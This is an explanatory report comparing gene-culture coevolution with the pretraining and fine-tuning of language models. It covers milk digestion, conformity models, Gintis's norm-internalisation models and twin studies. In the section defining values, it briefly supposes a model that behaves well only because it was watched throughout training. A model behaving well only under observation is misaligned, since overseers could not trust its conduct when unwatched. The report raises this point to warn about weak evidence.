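# Gene-culture coevolution as a model for how AI systems acquire values in pretraining and fine-tuning

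## What is gene-culture coevolution, and what is it being compared with?

Gene-culture coevolution, or dual-inheritance theory, is a theory in evolutionary biology and anthropology of how humans evolved. It holds that people inherit information both through genes and by learning from one another, and that each kind of inheritance changes how the other evolves. Researchers have applied it to traits as different as milk digestion and large-scale cooperation. It is also relevant to values, since what people prize or condemn may depend both on inborn dispositions and on the society they grew up in.

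Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also get their behaviour from more than one process. Developers first train a network on a very large body of human text, then train it further on a narrower set of examples, judgements and tasks. This resembles the human case in outline, but whether the resemblance goes further depends on the details of each.

### Culture as a second inheritance system

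Researchers on cultural evolution use the word "culture" more broadly than most people do. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, define it as all the information that individuals acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other forms of social learning. This definition covers recipes, swear words and the conviction that one should not eat pork, but not hunger or, strictly speaking, what a child finds out alone by touching a hot stove.

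The definition is imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out that Richerson and Boyd describe the "information" as a mental state but also allow that artefacts store some of it. And very little individual learning is free of other people's influence. Even learning that a stove is hot by touching it depends on somebody having built the stove.

This can be called inheritance, rather than just learning, because Darwin's argument for natural selection requires offspring to resemble their parents in traits that affect survival and reproduction, however that resemblance comes about. If people copy one another faithfully enough for variants to persist, and some variants spread better than others, then culture also shows descent with modification. Richerson and colleagues give the example of English, which descends from Shakespeare's language but has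 changed enough that modern speakers need help with his plays.

Some of the forces behind cultural change have close genetic counterparts. Mistakes in learning resemble mutation, and customs that kill their followers tend to die out, as harmful genes do. But people also choose what they learn, which they can't do with the genes they inherit. They attend more to people who are successful, prestigious, or similar to themselves, and they alter what they have learned before passing it on. They also learn from siblings, peers and strangers, whereas genes come almost entirely from parents.

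Cultural change can therefore be much faster than genetic change. When sweet potatoes that tolerate cool weather reached Highland New Guinea a few centuries ago, they set off a population explosion and a burst of social and economic innovation. Genetic change on that scale would normally take far longer. This report uses the neutral names "slow process" and "fast process" for the two halves of any such pair when it is unclear which, if either, corresponds to genes.

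### The founding programmes and the leash

Three pairs of researchers founded the field. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture; *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* dates the first such models to 1973. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* describes their 1981 book, in which they defined culture as traits learned by any non-genetic process and modelled how such traits can pass from person to person. The same year, Charles Lumsden and the biologist Edward O. Wilson published a rival theory that gave more weight to evolved mental dispositions that bias what people learn. In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the model that gave dual inheritance its name. Buskes (2016), in *Light Will Be Thrown*, credits them with treating culture as both a separate transmission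 channel and an influence on genes.

In a 1978 book, Wilson had already written the field's best-known sentence: "genes hold culture on a leash." He added that the leash is very long, but that values will inevitably be constrained according to their effects on the human gene pool, so his claim was about values from the start. In a lecture the next year, *Comparative Social Theory*, Wilson (1979) described a "dual track of inheritance" and said the cultural track was much faster. He still denied that culture could ever become fully independent of genes, and gave self-destruction and celibacy as examples of where innovation meets biological limits.

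The philosopher Holmes Rolston, in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, objects that microscopic genes cannot hold leashes, and that the metaphor's meaning is unclear without analysis. He prefers the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that human genes ensure that a person can acquire a culture but do not determine which one. Rolston's objection seems fair, because the leash metaphor could describe a weak constraint that rules out universal celibacy and little else, which is compatible with nearly every moral code in history, or a far stronger one that rules out most of those codes.

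Richerson and colleagues think that culture often changed first and genes followed, but they acknowledge that the evidence for the deep past is thin. The large brain of modern humans predates the elaborate culture of the Upper Palaeolithic by perhaps 150,000 years, which is awkward for a theory in which culture drove the process. They allow that their hypothesis may be wrong even for the later stages of human evolution.

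### Milk

The standard example is milk digestion. Infants digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals, including most people, stop making the enzyme as they mature. About 35 percent of people worldwide keep making it, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance*. Biologists call this lactase persistence. In Europe, it is associated mainly with a single genetic variant near the lactase gene.

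On the standard account, after people began to keep and milk animals, adults who could digest milk had some advantage over those who could not, and they left more surviving children. As the genetic variant for digesting milk spread, dairying became more useful, which encouraged more of it. *Not by selection alone*, by Kasser, Lala and colleagues, treats this kind of two-way causal loop as the core of the classic theory. A cultural practice changes which genes are advantageous, and the spread of those genes then changes how useful the practice is.

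There is good evidence that dairying came before lactase persistence. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reviews signs of milk use in Turkey and Britain among populations in which the trait was still absent or rare. Different genetic variants also produce the trait in different parts of the world. We would expect this if dairying created the selection pressure and several populations evolved the trait independently, but it would be unlikely if the genes had come first.

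The case also shows how slow the slow process is. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, an analysis of ancient DNA, puts the start of the European variant's rise at about 6,000 years ago and its selective advantage, $s$, at 0.0194. In the simplest model of selection, if $p$ is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, its odds grow by the factor $1+s$ each generation:

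$$\frac{p_{n}}{1-p_{n}} = (1+s)^n\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Going from 1 percent to 50 percent then takes about 240 generations, or about 6,700 years at 28 years per generation. This selection is among the strongest known in the human genome. Wilson had suggested that moderate selection could mostly replace one gene with another in as few as ten generations. By the same arithmetic, going from 1 percent to 50 percent in ten generations would need an advantage of nearly 60 percent per generation, which is too strong to call moderate.

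The textbook story implies that selection should have been stronger where and when people used more milk. Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They collected 6,899 animal-fat residues from ancient pottery at 554 sites, used the share of dairy fat to estimate milk use over about 9,000 years, and compared this with DNA from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people. Milk use was widespread from the beginning of farming in Europe, when almost no one there had the trait. The variant first appears around 4700 BC and was still uncommon until about 2000 BC. A model in which selection rose and fell with milk use explained the variant's spread no better than a model with constant selection.

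Other measures fit the genetic data much better. The data were 689 times more probable if selection followed swings in population size, a stand-in for famine, than if selection was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density, a stand-in for exposure to disease. Sunlight, which tracks latitude, also beat constant selection. These ratios compare models built on rough proxies, so they don't directly show what killed anyone. The proposed explanation is that people without the enzyme drank milk anyway, usually with nothing worse than discomfort, but that diarrhoea became dangerous when they were starving or already ill. The study undermines the idea that more milk simply meant more selection. Milk drinking is still necessary to the explanation, but it mattered in combination with hunger and infection, and farming life contributed to both.

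The effect of genes on culture, the other half of the loop, looks weaker than the textbook version suggests. Among British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, Evershed and colleagues found that 91.9 percent of people without the trait drank milk, compared with 93.3 percent of those with two copies of the variant. In China, where few adults have the trait, milk consumption grew more than 25-fold in five decades. The trait may have made more difference to Neolithic herders than it does to people who can shop at supermarkets. Still, Kasser and colleagues observe that researchers have in practice relaxed the requirement that genes and culture change together, and often show only that culture altered selection.

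Dairying does not always have the same genetic result. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, mentions the Mongolian steppe, where dairying is widespread but lactase persistence has never been common. Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, examined about 8,000 genomes from South Asia, the world's largest producer of dairy. In most groups, the frequency of the lactase persistence variant followed the share of ancestry from Eurasian steppe herders, who had brought it with them. Only the Toda and the Gujjar, who both live by herding, also showed strong selection for it. Because migration can also spread a gene, a match between a custom and a gene does not by itself show that either shaped the other.

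Selection in recent millennia was not confined to the ability to digest milk. Dutchen (2026), in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, reports on work with nearly 16,000 ancient genomes that found selection on hundreds of genes in West Eurasia over the last 10,000 years. Why each of these genes was useful then remains unclear. Lactase persistence shows that culture can redirect genetic evolution, but it is a poor model for how a person acquires a value. It depends on an enzyme, so the path from gene to trait is short, and no such path exists for honesty or loyalty.

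### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights, and its stages differ in what data developers use and what counts as an improvement.

**Pretraining** comes first and starts from random weights. The data are a corpus of web pages, books, code and other text, commonly trillions of tokens long. At each position the network assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure nudges the weights to reduce the loss

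$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. A probability of 0.5 on the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training signal is just what somebody wrote. Nothing in it marks a passage as wise or cruel, although developers do filter the corpus beforehand. Predicting text well takes grammar and facts, and it also takes some grasp of how people praise, blame and make excuses.

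Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If the text describes a woman asking a friend whether he likes the ugly scarf she knitted for him, the model may continue with a kind lie, a blunt truth or a joke, each about as often as similar passages in the corpus do.

Any later change to the weights is fine-tuning. In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect prompts and the answers they would like the model to give, written by people or by another model. The loss is usually the same as in pretraining, though it is often computed only on the answer's tokens. The model learns to imitate the examples, so if they include tactfully honest answers to the scarf question, it becomes more likely to answer that way. But an example doesn't show how bad the alternatives are.

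**Preference optimisation** supplies some of that. A judge, human or machine, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. A common assumption is that each answer $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, and that the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Developers can train a separate network, called a reward model, on many such judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

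In **reinforcement learning** the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The scores may come from a reward model, which is why this stage overlaps with preference optimisation. They may also come from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_0$. With the standard penalty, of strength $\beta$, the best possible result has a simple form:

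$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$. The starting model acts as a prior, a leaning that exists before new evidence arrives, and the reward reweights it. This is about the closest thing in AI training to Wilson's leash, except that developers choose how tightly it holds and can remove it.

In practice, developers repeat and interleave these stages, and some put question-and-answer material into late pretraining. Fine-tuning used to be brief compared with pretraining, but reinforcement learning has taken up a growing share of the computation, so it is safer to call fine-tuning "narrower" than "shorter". All the stages normally adjust the same weights.

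### What "value" means here

For a person, a value is a goal or standard held for its own sake. Someone who returns lost wallets only when they are on camera does not value honesty in this sense.

For a model, a value is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or judgements across many prompts. A model that replies tactfully about a scarf, for example, values tact only if it also does so when the wording changes and when the subject is a business report or a medical result. This definition does not assume that the model experiences anything.

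The human definition is more demanding than the one for models. It concerns why a person holds to a standard, while the one for models concerns only a pattern in what they produce. A model could meet its definition and still be like the man who watches for cameras, if it happened to be watched throughout training. Evidence that a model has a value therefore establishes less than evidence that a person has one.

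A child and an AI model are both shaped by an earlier, broader process and then a later, narrower one. A child inherits genes that all human societies largely share, then grows up in one of those societies. A model is pretrained on the writing of millions of people, then fine-tuned towards one developer's idea of a good assistant. Matching genes to pretraining and culture to fine-tuning is open to dispute, because the pretraining corpus is itself made of culture. Whether the likeness extends beyond the order and breadth of the two processes is an open question.

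## How can genes and culture together produce a value?

No gene leads directly to honesty or loyalty, so researchers usually propose that natural selection favoured a capacity to adopt norms, and that culture supplied the norms. A girl with this capacity will grow up to keep her promises, refuse pork, or both, depending on the people around her.

If this is right, the slow process need not contain many values itself and may mostly consist of a readiness to acquire them. The obvious difficulty is that a person who truly cares about a norm will sometimes follow it to her own disadvantage, and selection should eliminate such people unless they benefit in some other way. Most of the work on this problem is mathematical. A model can show that an explanation is consistent, and under what conditions, but not that events actually happened that way.

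### Copying the majority

The simplest ingredient is a bias in whom people copy. In conformist transmission, they copy the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose 60 percent of a village greets visitors with a handshake, and a newcomer picks up the habit with probability 0.6. This is unbiased copying, as *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains, even though in everyday terms she has conformed. Conformity in the technical sense requires a probability above 0.6.

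Boyd and Richerson published the standard model in their 1985 book, and *Model 5*, a tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, derives it. Each learner looks at three people picked at random. If all three have trait A, she adopts it, and if none has it, she doesn't. If two of the three have it, an unbiased learner would adopt it with probability 2/3, and conformity raises this to $2/3 + D/3$. If only one has it, conformity lowers the probability from 1/3 to $1/3 - D/3$. The number $D$ is the strength of the bias, from 0 for none to 1 for always following the majority. If a share $p$ of the population has the trait now, the share in the next round is

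$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{D}{3}\right) + 3p(1-p)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{D}{3}\right)$$

which simplifies to

$$p' = p + Dp(1-p)(2p-1)$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $D = 0.3$, the added term is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.0252$, so the share rises to about 0.725. After ten rounds, it reaches about 0.95. The European gene variant for digesting milk would need about 109 generations to rise from 0.7 to 0.95.

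The added term is zero when $p$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, but the middle point is unstable because any small departure from it grows. If two villages start at 55 and 45 percent, everyone in the first will tend to end up with the trait and no one in the second will, regardless of the trait's quality. Conformity therefore keeps groups different from one another. Newcomers with foreign habits are in the minority, so they or their children drift towards the local custom, and neighbouring peoples can keep intermarrying without their customs blending.

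With more than two variants, a custom can win without a majority. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the model to any number of variants. With three role models and a positive $D$, the share of variant $i$ changes according to

$$p_i' = p_i + Dp_i\left(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\right)$$

If three burial customs start at 40, 35 and 25 percent, the custom at 40 percent eventually takes over completely.

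Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, argue that selection would favour such a bias because a learner who follows the majority benefits from many other people's trial and error and is less exposed to any one person's mistakes. The bias itself has some experimental support. Denton and colleagues mention a task in which children had to decide which of two arrays had more dots. Older children conformed to other people's answers, while young children went against them.

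Data from whole populations are harder to interpret. Conformity produces an S-shaped curve when researchers plot the probability of adopting a variant against how common it is. Alberto Acerbi and colleagues argued that other biases, such as copying from a particular subset of people, can produce the same curve. Paul Smaldino and colleagues reran those simulations with different assumptions and found that the S shape mostly disappeared or became slight. An S-shaped curve therefore seems to be decent evidence of conformity, but not proof.

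A custom becomes a value for someone only when she internalises the norm, which means that she follows it for its own sake. Someone who shakes hands only because everybody else does may stop when she moves abroad.

### An allele for taking norms to heart

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003), the economist Herbert Gintis modelled how the capacity to internalise norms could evolve. He defines an internal norm as a pattern of behaviour that people enforce partly on themselves, through shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. A person uses her beliefs to work out how to get what she wants, whereas her values are among the things she wants. For example, a person who has internalised truthfulness tells the truth even when lying would benefit her.

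The model has one gene with two alleles, or alternative versions. One allele allows its carriers to internalise norms, and a single copy is enough. It costs a fraction $u$ of fitness (roughly, the number of surviving children), because the mental equipment is expensive. There is also one useful norm, such as personal hygiene or steady work habits, which multiplies the fitness of anyone who holds it by $1+t$. People without the allele cannot hold the norm at all. With $u = 0.05$ and $t = 0.20$, the fitnesses are:

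| Person | Fitness | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Has the allele and the norm | $(1-u)(1+t)$ | 1.14 |
| Has the allele, not the norm | $1-u$ | 0.95 |
| Lacks the allele | 1 | 1.00 |

Children inherit one allele from each parent. A child with the capacity is equally likely to copy either parent in holding the norm or not. Some of these children who don't learn the norm from their parents learn it from other people, more often when the norm is more common.

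A population in which almost everyone has internalised the norm is stable. People who fail to acquire the norm have fewer children, and the community converts some of those children anyway. Gintis could not fully prove this stability with algebra, because one of the quantities that determine it lies exactly on the borderline between stable and unstable. He therefore ran extensive simulations, and the state did not break down in any of them.

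Internalisation has trouble spreading when it is rare. Imagine a single internaliser in a population that has no others. He marries a woman without the allele, and in a steady population they have about two children. Each child has a one-half chance of inheriting the allele and, given the allele, a one-half chance of taking on his norm rather than her lack of it. He can therefore expect $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ of a child like himself, or 0.57 after multiplying by his fitness of 1.14. While internalisers are rare, their number shrinks by 43 percent every generation, even though each has higher fitness than the people around him. The state without internalisation is stable whenever $(1-u)(1+t)$ is below 2. With these numbers, the states with and without internalisation are both stable, so a species that starts without the capacity stays without it.

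Gintis gives four ways out. The thresholds below follow from putting the example's numbers into his model.

- The mental equipment may be useful for something else, so that $u$ is negative. Then the allele spreads whether or not there is any norm to learn.
- The norm may be extremely useful. Here $t$ would have to exceed about 1.1, so the norm would have to more than double the number of surviving children.
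- Children of mixed couples may prefer the parent who holds the norm. They would have to take after that parent about 88 percent of the time, rather than 50.
- Internalisers may marry one another. If a share $z$ of them do so and the rest marry at random, the growth factor becomes $1.14(1+z)/2$, which exceeds 1 only when $z$ is above about 0.75.

Gintis considers some combination of these plausible. Each of the three that depend on the norm looks demanding on its own, unless the norm is worth far more than 20 percent. In a later paper, *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality* (2011), he offers a reason the return could have been high. Hunting and preparing food take a whole childhood to learn, and practice brings the learner no immediate reward. Children who responded to their teachers' praise and scolding would have learned these skills better than children who didn't,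 and later had more children of their own. Once the brain structures for this were in place, they could also serve for moral values. This is a reasonable conjecture about prehistory, but the model doesn't test it.

### How a costly norm gets carried along

The norm so far benefits the person who holds it. Gintis next adds an altruistic norm, which benefits the group but reduces each holder's fitness by a fraction $s$. The same allele lets people internalise both norms. If $s = 0.05$, someone who holds both has a fitness of $1.14 \times 0.95 = 1.083$. This is lower than the fitness of someone who holds only the first norm, but higher than that of someone who cannot internalise any norm.

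Whether the altruistic norm lasts depends on $\gamma$, the strength of learning from people other than one's parents. If everyone in the community holds a norm, $\gamma$ is the share of children who missed it at home and learn it outside, from teachers, friends or priests. Suppose that nearly everyone is an altruist and one woman isn't. She avoids the cost, so she has $1/(1-s)$ times as many children as other people. About half of her children take after their altruistic father. Of the other half, a fraction $\gamma$ pick up the norm elsewhere. Each generation her kind therefore multiplies by

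$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-s}$$

which is less than 1 exactly when $s$ is less than $\gamma$. With $s = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.30$ it is about 0.74, so selfishness dies out even though it pays. If $s$ is greater than $\gamma$, the altruistic norm disappears and the useful one remains.

In biology, hitchhiking is when a gene spreads because it sits next to a beneficial one. Here a costly norm spreads because people acquire it with the same capacity that gives them beneficial norms. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) that altruism can succeed because people are docile, meaning ready to learn from others and accept their guidance, and because their rationality is bounded. Docile people gain a great deal from what others teach them, but they aren't clever enough to pick out the parts that serve only the group.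 The argument assumes that what society teaches is better, on the whole, than what people would work out alone, and *Simon's Selection Theory* examines this assumption in particular.

Gintis argues that evolution has not produced a gene that lets people accept the norms that help them and reject the ones that harm them, because altruistic norms have no common feature that would set them apart. If a norm did have such a feature, people would become immune to it and other norms would take its place. This argument is convincing for small harms mixed with benefits, but less so for a norm under which young men are expected to die in battle, where the harm is obvious.

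People need to internalise useful norms, rather than follow them selfishly whenever they help, because people do not try to maximise their number of descendants. They pursue food, comfort, status and so on, which tracked fitness well enough in the environments where those desires evolved. When culture began to change people's surroundings quickly, the old desires became poor guides to fitness, and genetic evolution was too slow to correct them. Imitating successful people would not help, because learners judge success by the same outdated desires. An internalised norm changes those desires. On this account, people who lack the capacity to internalise norms could imitate those who have it, but they don't want to.

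### Do people follow norms so blindly?

Sociologists have long complained about "oversocialized" pictures of human beings, in which people simply absorb whatever society teaches. In reality they notice when honest traders go broke. Gintis accepts the complaint and adds a second kind of learning, in which people who meet someone with a more rewarding set of norms sometimes switch to it. If $\alpha$ is the strength of this tendency, the altruistic state remains stable only if

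$$\alpha < \frac{\gamma - s}{1-\gamma}$$

With the numbers above, the limit is $0.25/0.70$, or about 0.36. The state in which people hold only the useful norm becomes stable once $\alpha$ exceeds $(\gamma-s)/(1+\gamma-s)$, which is 0.20. When $\alpha$ is between 0.20 and 0.36, both states are stable, and which one a society reaches depends on its history.

He expects payoff copying to be weak in practice, because people cannot easily tell moral norms from practical ones. They often believe that immoral acts cause disease, just as dirt does, and nobody can question more than a small part of what they have learned. But he thinks there are limits to what socialisation can instil. No society that based its incentives on the principle that people should contribute according to ability and take according to need has lasted long, he writes, and the model suggests that the reward for abandoning the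 principle was too high. The norms that catch on most easily may be those close to self-interest. For example, people usually benefit from telling the truth, so they can easily come to think that they ought to tell it.

A norm's cost also depends on what it requires. Suppose "always cooperate" costs 0.40 per person, which is more than a $\gamma$ of 0.30 can sustain. The norm "punish those who don't cooperate" may cost far less, because punishers share the work and seldom have to do it. If 80 percent of the group are punishers and 5 percent shirk, each punisher's cost is $0.05 \times 0.40/0.80 = 0.025$. A society might therefore be able to make people angry at cheats even if it can't make them love cooperation.

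### Competition between groups

Hitchhiking can spread a burdensome norm even if the norm benefits no one. For example, a norm of ruinous displays of physical prowess could spread this way. Punishment doesn't solve this problem, since people can punish departures from any rule. Chudek and colleagues give the example of tipping. People who don't tip embarrass their friends where tipping is the custom, and people who do tip may meet the same scorn where it isn't. Either custom is stable once it is common, as are food taboos that help nobody and even harmful practices such as eating the brains of dead relatives.

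Cultural group selection is the usual explanation for why so many norms are nonetheless useful. Groups settle on different norms, partly by chance. Those whose norms help them prosper then grow faster, conquer or absorb their neighbours, or attract migrants or imitators. Biologists have generally been sceptical of selection between groups when the differences are genetic, because even modest migration mixes the genes and wipes out the differences. Cultural differences can survive a lot of migration because migrants can adopt local norms.

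Gintis tested the idea in a simulated world of 256 groups, each starting with 100 people. Each group had its own costly norm, whose effect on members' fitness ranged from −1 to +1 if everyone followed it. In most runs, 5 percent of each group moved to a neighbouring group in each round. Migrants dropped their costly norm, an assumption he chose because it works against altruism. The system always settled within 100 rounds. The share of people following their group's costly norm rose from about 10 percent to more than 85 percent. The norms' average effect rose from roughly zero to above 0.9, and no group with a harmful norm survived. Learning from non-parents became stronger. Quickly copying whatever pays, which benefits individuals but was bad for groups, became weaker, with average $\alpha$ falling from 25 to 9 percent.

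Two features of the set-up help produce this result. First, the best norms nearly double everyone's fitness, while holding a norm lowers the holder's fitness by at most 10 percent. Second, 26 of the 100 people in every group carry the internalising allele from the start, so the simulation mostly skips the stage at which a lone internaliser's line dies out. The simulation is therefore better evidence that competition between groups sorts good norms from bad than that such competition explains how the capacity to internalise norms first arose.

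There is also evidence from history and the laboratory. Chudek and colleagues cite an analysis of New Guinea ethnographies by Joseph Soltis and colleagues, which found that even conquest, the slowest form of the process, can work within 500 to 1,000 years. They also cite the Nuer people of East Africa, who expanded into Dinka territory. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced this expansion to the two peoples' different beliefs about the payments due at marriage. In a laboratory experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, participants who could choose between institutions moved to the one that paid better and adopted its norms. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work among volunteers. The historical cases are more relevant but are weaker evidence, because expanding peoples usually differ from their neighbours in several ways at once. Laurent Lehmann and colleagues built models that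 cast doubt on some of the theory's conclusions, and Chudek and colleagues respond that those models make cultural learning too weak compared with the mixing of groups.

### Norms as one of the things people want

Real people hold norms to different degrees and weigh them against other things, whereas the model of the hitchhiking norm assumes that a person either holds a norm or doesn't. Gintis describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy with 450 students, in which one player could gain money at another's expense by sending a false message. When a lie gained the sender 1 and cost the partner 10, 17 percent of senders lied. When it gained 1 and cost 1, 36 percent did, and when it gained 10 and cost 10, 52 percent did. Most senders expected the partner to believe them, so a purely selfish player would have lied every time. Many of these students evidently valued honesty, but fewer of them stayed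 honest when a lie would gain them more money.

Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, a formula for how much a person wants each option. The theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson used one in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017). Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, adopt the same function with an extra factor for social rank. Without that factor it reads

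$$u(x) = (1-\eta)\,\pi(x) + v\,\eta\,x$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the person cooperates and 0 if not, $\pi(x)$ is the material payoff, and $v$ is the value of cooperation under the group's norm. The genetic trait $\eta$ ranges from 0, where a person cares only about material payoff, to 1, where they care only about the norm.

In such a model, punishment can make even people with a weak conscience cooperate. If cooperating brings a person a net loss of $c$, she will cooperate when $\eta$ is above $c/(c+v)$. With $c = v = 1$, she has to be more than half governed by the norm. If she would lose 0.8 through punishment for shirking, her net loss from cooperating is only 0.2, and the threshold falls to about 0.17. A weak conscience also reduces fitness less than a strong one, so selection within the group does less to remove it.

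Gavrilets and Richerson simulated populations that started with almost no internalisation of norms, and in which people could both cooperate and punish free riders. Groups struggled either against nature or against other groups, which *The right thing to do* (2017) calls "us-vs.-nature" and "us-vs.-them". Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishment. Promoting only participation was not effective. Most people typically ended up with intermediate levels of internalisation, though some runs also produced a few people who would sacrifice anything for the group and a few who were completely unaffected by norms.

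Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, looked more closely at which norms work. They simulated 500 groups of 16 people for 30,000 generations, with 40 rounds of a collective task in each lifetime. They varied how strongly the group's moral code praised cooperation and how strongly it praised punishment, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran each of the 121 combinations 25 times. Groups left descendants in proportion to how much their members had cooperated, and individuals within each group left descendants in proportion to their payoffs. Half of each group moved away every generation.

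Cooperation evolved when the moral code's praise for punishment was strong enough relative to its praise for cooperation. In those conditions, more than 80 percent of people cooperated, 30 to 50 percent punished, and the average weight on the code settled between 0.2 and 0.4. Cooperation evolved reliably with both kinds of praise at 0.5, but fell to about 3 percent with praise for cooperation at 1.0 and praise for punishment still at 0.5.

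A stronger norm of cooperation produced almost no cooperation. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free riders easily exploit people who internalise such a norm, and that these people therefore have fewer children, so the capacity to internalise norms doesn't spread and nobody is left to enforce them. The cooperative societies contained a minority of committed punishers and many selfish people who cooperated to avoid punishment, so good behaviour was a poor guide to who held the value. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) reaches a related result with another model, in which people internalise whatever most of their group does. In that model, a minority of internalisers can raise cooperation among everyone else.

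Kido and Takezawa first let conformity, or copying the majority, evolve from near zero in the collective task, and it stayed near zero. They then assumed that conformity had evolved earlier for other purposes, so people began with a fair amount of it, an average weight of 0.3. With this change, cooperation appeared under many more moral codes. About 60 percent cooperated even when the code praised nothing, and more than 70 percent did so under the code that had previously produced 3 percent. In many runs, conformity held cooperative groups together at first, then punishment took over that role and conformity declined. Societies that came to rely on punishment averaged 86 percent cooperation, compared with 39 percent for those that still relied on conformity.

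One run of the model also shows the different roles of genetic and cultural inheritance. The capacity to internalise rose slowly for about 1,200 generations. Then, within roughly 100 generations, groups split sharply into cooperative and uncooperative ones, and cooperation spread through the population. Throughout, the groups differed little in their genes. Nearly all of the difference between them was in behaviour, and competition between groups acted on that difference.

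These results depend on several assumptions. Groups multiply because their members cooperate, so the competition rewards cooperation by design. People also start each generation with a random strategy. When Kido and Takezawa let children learn their strategy from their parents instead, conformity kept selfish groups selfish and cooperation could not emerge. Social structure also matters. Lozano and colleagues added fights in which the winner takes the loser's share of what the group has produced. When rank could rise and fall without limit, the losers cooperated, the winners lived off them, and hardly anyone internalised the norm. Capping differences in rank restored internalisation and widespread cooperation.

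All these utility models also assume that the weight people give to norms is genetic, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts. No one has found an allele like the one in the hitchhiking model, and a real capacity of this kind would presumably involve many genes.

The least realistic assumption may be that the moral code never changes. In the run just described, the code stays fixed for the 1,250 generations that cooperation takes to spread, or about 35,000 years at 28 years per generation. Yet the original argument for internalisation was that culture changes too fast for genes to adapt. Kido and Takezawa acknowledge that a fuller model would let moral codes evolve and compete.

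Some work does let norms change, within a single lifetime. *Modelling social norms*, a review of this field, sets out a model by Gavrilets in which each person has a personal norm $y$, her own view of the right action. After acting and watching the people around her, she revises it:

$$y' = y + \alpha_1(x-y) + \beta_1(X-y) + \gamma_1(G-y)$$

Her norm moves towards what she herself did ($x$), what her peers did on average ($X$), and what an authority recommends ($G$). The coefficients, which are separate from the $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ used above, measure how strongly each one pulls. Suppose she thinks it right to give 20 percent of her harvest to the village, but gave 60 percent under pressure, while her neighbours gave 80 percent and the priest asked for everything. If all three coefficients are 0.1, her own standard rises from 20 to 38 percent. Part of that rise comes from her own behaviour,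 because giving more than she thought she should leads her to think she should give more.

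## What shows that human values have both genetic and cultural sources?

Researchers cannot assign children at random to different parents and societies, so they study situations that come close. Twins grow up in the same home but share either all or only some of their genes. Migrants' children grow up in one society with parents from another. Such cases give good evidence that both genes and culture affect people's values. There is much less evidence that genes and values changed each other over time, which is what coevolution requires.

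### Twins

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary among people. In the simplest twin model, identical twins correlate at $r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2$ and fraternal twins at $r_{DZ} = h^2/2 + c^2$. Here $h^2$ is heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within one population that goes with genetic differences. The term $c^2$ is the share that goes with surroundings that make twins alike, such as their home. Solving the two equations gives

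$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}$$

The remainder, $1 - r_{MZ}$, covers experiences that twins don't share, as well as errors of measurement.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier German twin study of two political attitudes. For right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and established convention, identical twins correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins at 0.60. The standard twin formulas give a heritability of 0.56 and a shared-environment term of 0.32. For social dominance orientation, a preference for ranking some groups above others, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which give 0.08 and 0.58. But the twins' parents also resembled each other on these attitudes, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.42. When people marry partners who are genetically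 like themselves, their fraternal twins share more than half of the varying genes, so the formulas overstate the effect of shared environment. Researchers can correct for this if they also collect data from the parents.

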